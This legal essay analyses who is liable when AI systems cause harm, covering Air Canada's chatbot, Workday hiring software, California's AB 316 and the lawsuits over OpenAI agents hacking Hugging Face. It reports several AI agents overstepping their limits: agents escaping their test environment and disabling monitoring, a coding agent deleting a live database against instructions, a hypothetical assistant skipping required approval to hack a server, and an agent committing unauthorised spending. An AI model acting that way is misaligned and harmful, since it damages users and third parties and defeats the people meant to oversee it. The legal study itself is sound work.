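Campaigners were disappointed. Løvold quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, calling the result "an empty agreement". But the agreement keeps the subject on the agenda, and the governments could still adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. That would also require consensus, so Russia or the United States could block it again.

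## Companies and AI agents in court

Civil courts can't put off the hardest questions as easily as the governments in Geneva did with autonomous weapons, because courts must deal with the cases people bring. By late 2026 these included claims about AI systems that had misled a passenger, rejected job applicants and broken into another company's computers. Only the passenger's case has reached a final decision. A judge has made preliminary rulings in the job applicants' case, and no ruling in the lawsuits over the break-in was publicly known by early December 2026.

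### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the airline's discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to another page of the website, where the airline said it did not accept claims after the trip. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused to pay, though one of its representatives later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words".

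In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled for a passenger. The airline had argued that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

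People often wrongly attribute the phrase about a separate legal entity to Air Canada. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, repeats a BBC report that made this mistake. The airline's actual argument was even less plausible. Read literally, it would free Air Canada from liability for what its human staff tell customers, which contradicts the ordinary rule of vicarious liability. Air Canada did not explain why it thought the argument was right.

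Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss. The airline's best argument was that the correct information was one click away. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, and should not have to check one part against another.

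He gave little support for his finding of negligence. He did not discuss how the chatbot worked or whether anyone had tested it, because Air Canada gave him no information about it. By holding the airline responsible for "all the information on its website", he came close to imposing strict liability, although he wrote in terms of reasonable care. A company that could show careful testing and quick corrections would have a better defence, at least if the court took the negligence requirement seriously.

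Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. By Rivers's own figures for the fares and taxes, the damages should have been $670.88, but he made two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour.

No other court or tribunal has to follow the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The tribunal decided the case on written submissions, Moffatt had no lawyer, and the airline relied on contract terms without providing a copy of them. Hedley's message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), calls it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem "rather superficially". Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools that follow a fixed program.

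The result still seems right, since Air Canada would probably have lost if an employee had typed the same answer. But the chatbot only supplied information, and people at the airline decided whether to pay the refund. The case therefore gives little guidance on an AI agent that makes the payment itself.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and was rejected every time. Mobley is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

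The federal discrimination laws Mobley relied on mainly bind employers, and Workday was not his prospective employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, decided in July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco considered several arguments for holding Workday liable anyway. She rejected his argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because he had not shown that it recruited or sought out candidates for employers. She also found that he had not stated a claim against Workday under California law for aiding and abetting discrimination.

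But she let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent. The federal laws also cover an employer's agents, and she held that a company can become one when employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. The possible agent, in the legal sense, is Workday the company, not its software, so the argument doesn't require a program to have legal personality, which it lacks.

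According to Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, the judge asked the lawyers whether anybody would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold employers a tool that screened out everyone who attended a historically Black college. If the employers didn't know about the filter, it would be hard to show that they had meant to discriminate, and the vendor could say that it employed nobody. Treating the vendor as the employers' agent allows it to be held liable. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination laws, had urged the court to let the case continue, according to Mondaq's *Mobley v. Workday*.

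Mobley's case could also proceed without proof that an algorithm intended to discriminate. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) reports that the judge dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but kept those for "disparate impact". A hiring practice has a disparate impact if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended that result. The employer or its agent can defend the practice, for example by showing that the job requires it. This test suits software well because an expert can examine which applicants it rejected without having to establish intent.

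Delegation left the driver liable in the speeding cases, and in Mobley's case it could also make Workday liable, as the company that accepted the task. Applicants can still sue the employers. Holding Workday liable seems fair, because it designed the tools and an employer may be unable to examine them. But the theory depends on employers having handed over part of the decision. If the evidence shows that Workday's customers set the criteria and chose whom to reject, Workday would look more like a company that sells spreadsheets, and the argument for its liability would be weaker.

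At this stage Judge Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true, and she decided only that, if true, they could make Workday an agent. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. As of early December 2026, no ruling on whether the tools discriminated was publicly known.

### Which defences AB 316 leaves open

California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI began as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) and is now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. Its author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, announced in October 2025 that the governor had signed it. The Senate's analysts cited Air Canada's argument as an attempt at this defence, but said they knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it. One of the bill's sponsors thought the ban would still save claimants from waiting decades while companies tested new theories in court.

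Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that a judge might read the ban as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to causation or someone else's fault. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to protect such evidence. If a company's AI agent sends a customer's savings to a stranger and the customer sues in California, the company could still offer evidence of the agent's behavior that is relevant to those issues.

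| What the company argues | Does section 1714.46 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The agent chose to make the transfer by itself, so the company is not responsible | No |
| The transfer did not cause the loss, because a thief had already stolen the money | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen this type of harm | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The customer gave a stranger the password to the agent | Yes, as evidence of comparative fault |
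| The customer validly agreed to give up such claims | Yes, as another affirmative defence |

An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even if the claimant proves everything she has to prove. Causation and foreseeability are not usually affirmative defences, because the claimant has to prove them. The California Legislature nevertheless listed evidence about them as an affirmative defence, which is untidy drafting, though the intention is clear enough.

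The first argument in the table is harder to separate from the third. A company could agree not to say that the agent acted autonomously, then call an engineer to testify that nobody could have predicted its behaviour. Much of that testimony would be the same as if the company had argued autonomy. The judge would probably have to admit it as evidence on foreseeability and tell the jury that autonomy alone is no excuse.

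AB 316 also doesn't create a new claim, so a person harmed by an AI agent still needs to prove negligence, a defective product or some other recognised wrong. The law applies equally to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. If a small business uses an agent built by a large developer, neither company can defend itself by blaming the agent's autonomy, though each can still argue that the other was at fault.

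### Executive Order 14409

AB 316 applies to civil claims, while the federal government has addressed criminal enforcement. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. In section 4, he told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer. The order names the existing federal crimes of identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. It also mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully, if someone then uses the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

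This clearly covers a criminal who sends an agent to steal passwords, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to enter. The named crimes require a guilty state of mind, such as knowledge or an intent to defraud, and a president cannot remove that requirement by executive order. A prosecutor would still have to prove that a person or company had that state of mind, as in the case against Coscia.

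The order sets no rule on civil liability and gives nobody a right to enforce against the government. Most of it concerns the security of government systems and a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models before release. It adds little on responsibility beyond setting which cases prosecutors should take first.

### The coding agent that deleted a database

In April 2026 The Guardian reported on PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its recent backups within seconds. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude model. During a routine task, it ran into an access problem and tried to solve the problem by deleting stored data. Crane had not asked for a deletion, and the agent had instructions not to take destructive steps without permission.

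PocketOS and the car rental businesses that used it bore the immediate loss. Renters were arriving to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS had a three-month-old backup, and Crane helped the businesses piece together later bookings from payment records and emails. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data, so the lasting harm was mostly disruption and extra work.

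No court decided who should have paid. A rental business could complain to PocketOS, with which it had a contract, and PocketOS could hardly defend itself by saying that the agent had disobeyed. If PocketOS then tried to recover the cost, its suppliers could point to any contract terms limiting their liability. They could also blame each other or PocketOS, because the agent had used a credential with more permissions than the task needed and the recent backups were not safely separated from the data. Comparative fault would suit such a dispute well.

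Packin could have touched the brake when his car began to speed, but Crane had no similar chance because the deletion was over within seconds. Somebody had to take any useful precautions beforehand, such as limiting what the agent could reach.

### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 hundreds of experimental OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not told them to, and says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. At least three lawsuits rely on the attack.

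| Date | Who is suing | Who is being sued | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2026 | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | OpenAI | California's computer crime law |
| 12 November 2026 | Public Citizen and three other groups | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition |
| 16 November 2026 | The State of California | OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance |

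California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. The case appears to be the first by an American state over the incident, according to the BBC, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state does not have to show that a particular customer lost money, and a statement can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised secure testing and constant oversight but did not provide them. That part of the case would be about what OpenAI told people even if its agents had never attacked anyone.

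A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean air or a usable road. A public authority can ask a judge to order whoever is responsible to stop it. California courts have applied the doctrine to companies that promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

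OpenAI could reply that a break-in at one private company is not an injury to the public, and that a nuisance has to be a continuing condition, not an attack that is over. The state would probably answer with the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, in which Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He says the agents' other targets included a foreign government's health databases and OpenAI's own systems. If he can prove this, he can more easily describe the danger as continuing, but the number of incidents doesn't show how serious they were.

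Bonta wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and pay civil penalties. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an Associated Press report, says he also wants the company to give up profits from the practices he considers risky. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If she counted one for every Californian who received a misleading promise, the maximum could be billions of dollars. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than either sum.

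### Whether the attack was foreseeable

Bonta's main argument about fault is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He says OpenAI knew its models were good at hacking and sometimes behaved destructively to complete a task, but removed safeguards from them for testing and put them in an environment with known weaknesses. In the weeks before the attack, he says, the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped.

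A company that ignores a sign that its agents have escaped looks reckless, while one that misses the sign may only be careless. Bonta doesn't have to say yet which OpenAI did, and may never have to, because neither of his two claims necessarily depends on it. The allegation resembles the SEC's finding about the error emails at Knight Capital, but Knight accepted the SEC's order, whereas OpenAI has not accepted Bonta's account. He makes his allegations "based on information and belief", which means that the state believes them but still has to prove them.

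Bonta cites OpenAI's own warnings over nearly a decade about AI-powered cyberattacks, its research on how hard advanced models are to supervise, and its report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. This is good evidence that OpenAI knew of the general danger. Using it against OpenAI could also discourage other companies from publishing such research, although a company that kept quiet would risk looking much worse if the facts came out in court.

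### OpenAI's answer

In the reports Bot Mutiny reviewed, OpenAI had not answered the complaint in court by 17 November. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. He said most incidents the company had found were of low severity and had little or no effect. He added that since July OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

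The point about other companies has some force as a complaint about fairness, because the state has sued only OpenAI even though Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported similar attacks by their models. The groups in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sued five companies. Their allegations include an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

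The argument that other laboratories have the same problem is a weak legal defence. American courts have accepted at least since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that a whole industry can be careless. In that case, the court held the owner of two tugboats liable for not giving them working radios, although few other tugs had them. The argument may even help the state on foreseeability, because OpenAI will find it harder to say that nobody could have expected the problem if every major laboratory has identified it.

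The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive to the Attorney General's office. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. The judge may have to resolve this dispute first, because outsiders can't assess what was foreseeable without knowing what OpenAI's staff saw before the attack.

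### Knowledge and the computer crime claim

LASST's lawsuit tests AB 316 more directly. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused someone else to do so (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agents did the hacking by themselves. "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," the group argued (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, Axios, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

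AB 316 may help LASST less than it hopes. The law can prevent OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as an excuse, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and an agent's own "knowledge" is unlikely to count. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control. If employees knew that and left the agents running, LASST has a serious argument that OpenAI knowingly caused the access. The claim is much weaker if they found out only when Hugging Face told them, even if the testing was careless.

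The Singapore majority in Quoine's case faced a similar problem and took into account what the person running a program learned before the trade. That reasoning would help LASST if OpenAI's staff had received warnings in time to stop the agents. But the Singapore court was interpreting contract law, and a Californian judge applying a computer crime statute could easily require knowledge of the access itself.

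Another difficulty is that AB 316 applies when AI has allegedly caused a harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST. Unless the nonprofit can show that the attack also harmed it, OpenAI could argue that the ban does not apply to this lawsuit.

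## Applying the doctrines to an AI agent that exceeds its instructions

The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack may produce a ruling on who pays when an AI agent does something nobody told it to do. For now, one of the most detailed attempts at an answer is a hypothetical case in the discussion paper that Singapore's IMDA published in May 2026, two months before the attack.

### Alice, Company Y and the hacked server

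Company Y offers a personal AI assistant that uses a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. In its terms, Y allows everyday tasks such as booking restaurants and forbids illegal ones. Y also states that the assistant may take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for whatever it does.

Alice gives the agent access to a document containing her phone number and credit card details, with a spending limit. A cloud company, Z, stores the document on its servers. With each new task, she tells the agent to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step, such as making a purchase.

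Alice tells the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document, and it hacks into Z's servers to get it. Z had taken the security measures standard in its industry. The hack causes more downtime, which costs Z money, and the agent accidentally makes other people's documents public. Identity thieves use the leaked data, and some of those people lose money. In its written reasoning, the agent describes the hack as a high-impact step that calls for Alice's permission, but notes that she is asleep and the class might soon be full.

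Alice is the user. Y is the system provider, and it built the agent on a separate developer's model. Another company supplied the tool that controls the browser, but that company is the least likely to be liable because the tool worked correctly. The case has no business deployer, so suppose a second version in which Alice is booking a training course for work, and her employer, a firm of architects, chose the agent and gave it to its staff.

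The table shows the likely results, mostly under English and Singapore law.

| Doctrine | Alice (user) | Her employer (deployer) | Y and the model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence by delegation | Removes an excuse only | Removes an excuse only | Removes an excuse only |
| Duty to supervise | Probably not liable | Possibly liable | Y possibly, for poor oversight features |
| Liability for missing controls | Not liable | Liable only if a specific rule applies | Liable only if a specific rule applies |
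| Negligence | Probably not liable | Possibly liable | Y is the likeliest defendant |
| Non-delegable duty | Not liable | Not liable to these victims | Not liable |
| Vicarious liability | Not liable | Liable only if Alice was at fault | Liable only for their own staff's fault |
| *Rylands v Fletcher* | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| EU product liability | Not liable | Not liable | Covered, but not for these losses |

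### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published its legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026. The taskforce says a team of six drafted it in consultation with eight other experts. One of those experts, Whittaker, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Judges may therefore give this one some weight, even though it does not bind them.

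The statement covers only harm that nobody intended and, like IMDA's paper, it leaves out data protection law. The omission is significant for Alice's case because the people whose documents leaked might well start with a data protection claim against Z.

The panel thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). But A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the panel also expected courts to have difficulty imposing liability on AI providers at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops. These views are hard to reconcile, but perhaps the panel was more confident about liability for agents that fail in familiar ways than for agents that act in ways nobody expected.

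### Delegation, supervision and missing controls

Packin and Baker could not escape a driver's duty by leaving their speed to cruise control. By the same reasoning, neither Alice nor Y can defend a claim by saying that the agent did it, and in California AB 316 would bar that defense. Even without that defense, Z needs another doctrine to make Alice pay, because Packin had a duty to keep below 50 mph but Alice had no duty to guarantee that nobody would break into Z's servers.

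A duty to supervise probably does not provide one. The master of the Solong had to keep a lookout at all times, but no similar rule requires Alice to stay awake while software books a class. Members of IMDA's group proposed judging her by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do. Such a person might tell the agent to ask before risky steps, as Alice did, but would be unlikely to watch the screen at midnight, since having to do so would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

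Her employer is easier to blame, because it can decide which tasks its agents perform, what data they can access and when they run. If it let agents work overnight with nobody available to answer their requests for approval, it created the situation in which the agent went ahead without permission.

Knight Capital violated the Market Access Rule simply by lacking reasonable controls. No general rule of that kind covers personal assistants, so a missing control matters mainly as evidence of negligence, and it could be good evidence against Y. Alice's safeguard was only an instruction in a prompt, which the agent could ignore, much as Citigroup's trader could click past the soft warnings. Y could have added a hard block, such as separate software that stops the agent when a website refuses it access. Y might reply that websites fail all the time and that such a block would stop many harmless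 tasks. Those failures would justify letting the agent try again later, but not letting it break in.

### Negligence

Z first has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care. IMDA's group generally agreed that each company's carelessness could foreseeably harm Z and the other victims. The difficulty was proximity, a close enough relationship between the two sides. If Y owes a duty to Z, it may owe one to every company whose website its agents might visit.

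The House of Lords faced a similar problem in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970). Officers in charge of young offenders on an island went to bed, and some of the boys escaped and damaged a yacht. The court held that the officers could owe a duty to the owners of nearby property, because they controlled the boys and the danger to the yachts was obvious. Z could argue that it was in the yacht owner's position, since Alice had given the agent a link to a document on Z's servers. This argument is stronger against Y than against the model developer, which had less control over how anyone would use the agent.

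Y sells a finished product that can do almost anything, so it falls between developers of general-purpose models, whom the UK panel thought less exposed to liability, and developers of narrow applications. A&O Shearman reports that the panel also thought an application developer might be more likely to take on a duty if it had already issued updates to fix risks. That could discourage companies from issuing updates, but leaving a known fault in place makes an accident more likely and a lawsuit harder to defend.

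Z and the leak victims would face a further problem in England because they lost money without suffering injury or physical damage. English courts usually allow negligence claims for purely financial loss only when the defendant assumed responsibility to the claimant. Singapore's courts apply a single test for duty of care to every kind of loss, so the claimants would have a better chance there.

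If there is a duty, the next issue is what reasonable care required. IMDA suggests that a model developer could train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and could tell its customers about any remaining weaknesses. Y could test how often its agent disobeys users or breaks the law, and add features that let people approve or stop its actions. Y's warning that the agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions" is too vague to help Alice much, and Z never agreed to it.

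Causation is also difficult, because the hack resulted from some mixture of the model's training, Y's design and Alice's request. The agent's written reasoning would help Alice, since it suggests that a better prompt would have made no difference. But IMDA warns that such text may not accurately describe how the model reached its decision. If Y had failed to keep proper records, an English court could draw inferences in the claimants' favour. The identity theft victims would also have to explain why Y should pay for what criminals did, because someone else's deliberate crime often breaks the chain of causation.

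Z's own conduct could reduce the damages it receives. Its security was standard for the industry, but some in IMDA's group wondered whether companies should now take precautions specifically against AI agents, such as CAPTCHA tests. Courts may expect more such precautions as agents become common. Even so, it seems wrong to reduce a company's compensation much because it failed to anticipate someone else's software breaking in.

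The agent might also have hacked Z even though everyone took reasonable care. The UK panel, quoted by Freshfields, says that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", except where product liability applies. In Alice's case, Z and the people whose data leaked would bear their own losses.

Alice's greatest legal risk may come from contract. She stores a document with Z, so she presumably accepted its terms. If those terms make customers responsible for any software they connect to the service, Z could sue her for breach without proving that she was careless. Y's terms also make her responsible, but they pose less risk because Z is not a party to them and generally can't enforce them.

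### Why the employer does not answer for the agent

The UK panel ruled out vicarious liability for an AI system itself, but employers are still liable for staff who misuse one. In the workplace version, the architects who employ Alice would be liable if she had carelessly told the agent to get her a place by any means necessary. But she told it to ask first, so she probably did nothing wrong, in which case they are not vicariously liable.

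The result would probably be different if a human assistant had hacked Z to get Alice onto the course. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Co* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to obstruct a rival bus, although his employer had expressly forbidden this. The employer was still liable because the driver was doing his job, though in a forbidden way. The agent was also doing its job in a forbidden way. A firm that replaces an assistant with an agent may therefore reduce its liability for the same misconduct.

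*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) proposes to close this gap by making deployers liable for tortious harm that their machines cause in the course of deployment. The law would treat the machines as "pure legal agents without legal personhood". Z would then have a claim against the architects even if Alice and her managers had been careful. However, a court would have to decide what counts as wrongful behaviour by a machine, even though tort duties apply only to people and organisations. This would be fairly easy for a break-in, which would clearly be wrongful if a person did it, but harder for a medical agent's reasonable-looking mistake.

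In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) compares an agent that drifts from its task to an employee on a "frolic", the old legal term for going off on one's own business. Employers are not vicariously liable for frolics. The comparison works for an agent that starts mining cryptocurrency instead of booking a class, but it works less well for Alice's agent, because that agent never stopped trying to book the class.

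Non-delegable duties don't help Z either. The UK panel added them to its final statement, according to Mills & Reeve, but they protect only particular people, such as a hospital's patients. Neither Alice nor her employer owed such a duty to Z or to the other people with documents on its servers. If the deployer were a hospital whose agent got around a failed login and changed a patient's drug dose, the patient would have a much better claim.

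### *Rylands v Fletcher* and other forms of strict liability

The rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* applies to someone who brings onto their land, for a non-natural use, something likely to do damage if it escapes. The analogy with an AI agent is attractive because Y created something for its own profit, it got past the limits meant to contain it, and it harmed a stranger. IMDA notes that courts have applied the rule beyond reservoirs, including to hot works such as welding.

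But the rule covers harm from a neighbour's use of land, which did not cause Z's loss. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords confirmed that the rule protects interests in land and covers only exceptionally dangerous uses. Judges could drop the requirement of a connection with land, but they have been narrowing the rule for decades.

They would also have to decide that AI agents are dangerous enough. Huberman argues that autonomous machines are unlike explosives or wild animals, because some of them will be safer than the people they replace. This argument is good for self-driving cars but weaker for an agent whose supplier warns that it may do unexpected things, though most of what such an agent does, such as booking a restaurant, carries little danger.

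Even a generous court would still face the problem of unpredictable behaviour. In *Cambridge Water Co v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), the House of Lords held that a defendant is liable under *Rylands* only if the type of damage was foreseeable, even though the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness.

Legislators could create a different kind of strict liability. IMDA's group discussed letting victims claim against any of a defined set of companies, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer, which would then split the cost. Alternatively, one company could pay first, as British insurers must for self-driving cars, and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The people whose data leaked would benefit most, because they could not realistically investigate how a model works.

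Some of the group objected that companies would face unlimited liability, since one agent can harm a great many people. Legislators could cap the liability, or apply it only to high-risk uses or consumer products. The objection that strict liability treats careful and careless companies identically seems overstated, because a careful company should have fewer accidents to pay for and could recover more from the other companies. The group's concern that users might become careless if someone else always pays is more persuasive, but a court could reduce the compensation of a user who was at fault.

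### The EU's new product liability rules

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive, would cover an assistant like Y's if Y put it on the EU market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider the product's ability to learn after release. An assistant that hacks a server to book a class would very likely be defective under this test.

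Y would be liable as the manufacturer. The model developer could be liable too, if its model was a defective component that made the whole product defective. Alice would not be liable under the directive, and normally her employer would not be either, because neither made the agent. A business that substantially modified the agent could count as a manufacturer.

But the directive would probably give the victims no claim. Only individuals can claim, which excludes Z. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they did not use professionally. The directive does not cover purely financial loss or breaches of privacy by themselves, which are what the identity theft victims suffered. If the agent had deleted a family's photographs from Z's servers instead of publishing other people's documents, the family would have had a claim.

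Y might also have a defence if the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though EU countries have some freedom to remove that defence. Y could hardly rely on it if its own terms warned customers that the agent might act unexpectedly.

### Actual and apparent authority

In the law of agency, an agent acts for a principal. Actual authority is what the principal has told the agent it may do, plus whatever is necessary or incidental to that. Apparent authority comes from what the principal has led other people to believe the agent may do. If a shop owner privately tells the manager not to order more than £1,000 of stock, a supplier who doesn't know this can usually enforce a £1,500 order, because owners normally let managers place such orders.

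An AI agent can't be an agent in this legal sense. Both sides must agree to an agency relationship, and the agent owes the principal duties such as loyalty. Software can't consent, owe duties or be sued. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, says that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) points out that the *Restatement* qualifies this with "at present", and that some scholars already disagree because AI agents use discretion much as human agents do.

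The distinction can matter in practice. Yao retells a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

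A human assistant who did this would have had no actual authority. Apparent authority would have depended on what Heyneman himself had led the organisers to believe, and asking someone to arrange meetings does not obviously imply permission to spend $31,000. But if the AI agent is only a tool, a court could treat its message as Heyneman's own. He would then be bound unless the organisers knew, or perhaps should have known, that it was a mistake. The rule that software can't be an agent may therefore protect users less than if they had hired a person.

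### Applying agency rules by analogy

Kolt uses agency law as a guide to how new rules for AI agents might work, but doesn't claim that it directly governs them. Under the *Restatement*, a principal is liable for an agent's wrong if the agent had actual authority to commit it or if the principal later ratified it. Alice had not authorised the hack. She might have ratified it, though, if she learned how the agent had got her place and still kept the place, because a person can sometimes ratify an act by knowingly accepting its benefit.

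The *Restatement* also makes principals liable for their own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. That rule would apply to the architects if they had given the assistant to staff without checking whether it obeyed instructions. It would probably not apply to Alice, because she can't be expected to test a consumer product before using it.

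Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply the same two ideas to AI agents. A person who carelessly chooses an agent could be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then delegates parts of the task to other agents, Gabison and Xian think a negligent supervision claim is more likely, because the person did not choose those other agents.

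The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, objects that agency "ceases to be useful" just when AI becomes most problematic. Principals are not liable for acts beyond an agent's authority, and the worst accidents are likely to involve such acts. Kolt also quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that a rule based on control would reward people for failing to control their software. These are good objections to the rule about authority, but they are much less convincing against the rule about negligent selection and supervision, which makes people liable for poor control.

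Kolt proposes asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. In Alice's case, that points to Y and the model developer. Wealth is a sensible consideration when deciding who should buy insurance, but on its own it is a poor reason to call somebody a wrongdoer.

### How much of the harm must be foreseeable

The type of harm must be foreseeable, but the manner in which it happens need not be, and the two can be hard to separate. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that badly burned him. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, so the defendant was liable.

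A year later, the Court of Appeal reached a different result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964). A worker had knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid, and an unexpected chemical reaction threw the liquid over another worker. The employer could have foreseen burns from a splash, but the court treated an eruption as a different kind of accident. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, and lawyers for Y would cite the second.

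Z would describe its harm broadly, as financial loss from a misbehaving agent, while Y would describe it narrowly, as loss from a cyberattack that nobody ordered. IMDA's paper says the hack was arguably an "abnormal and disproportionate escalation" for a personal assistant.

That argument was stronger in May 2026 than it is now. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* says the incident raises exactly the questions the UK panel examined. Courts judge foreseeability at the time of the breach, so a company that released an assistant today would find it harder to claim surprise. Y could reply that OpenAI's agents were experimental and taking part in a cybersecurity test, which is very different from booking a class.

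The UK panel's wording may give defendants another argument. It refers to whether "acts of the kind in question" were unforeseeable, which sounds more like the manner of the harm than its type. If courts followed that wording literally, Y could avoid liability for a foreseeable type of loss because the agent caused it in a new way. A fair compromise would be to describe the act in general terms, as getting around a restriction that blocks the agent's task, rather than as breaking into a cloud server at midnight. The general behaviour is a known problem, as in IMDA's real example of an agent that bypassed an engineer's approval.

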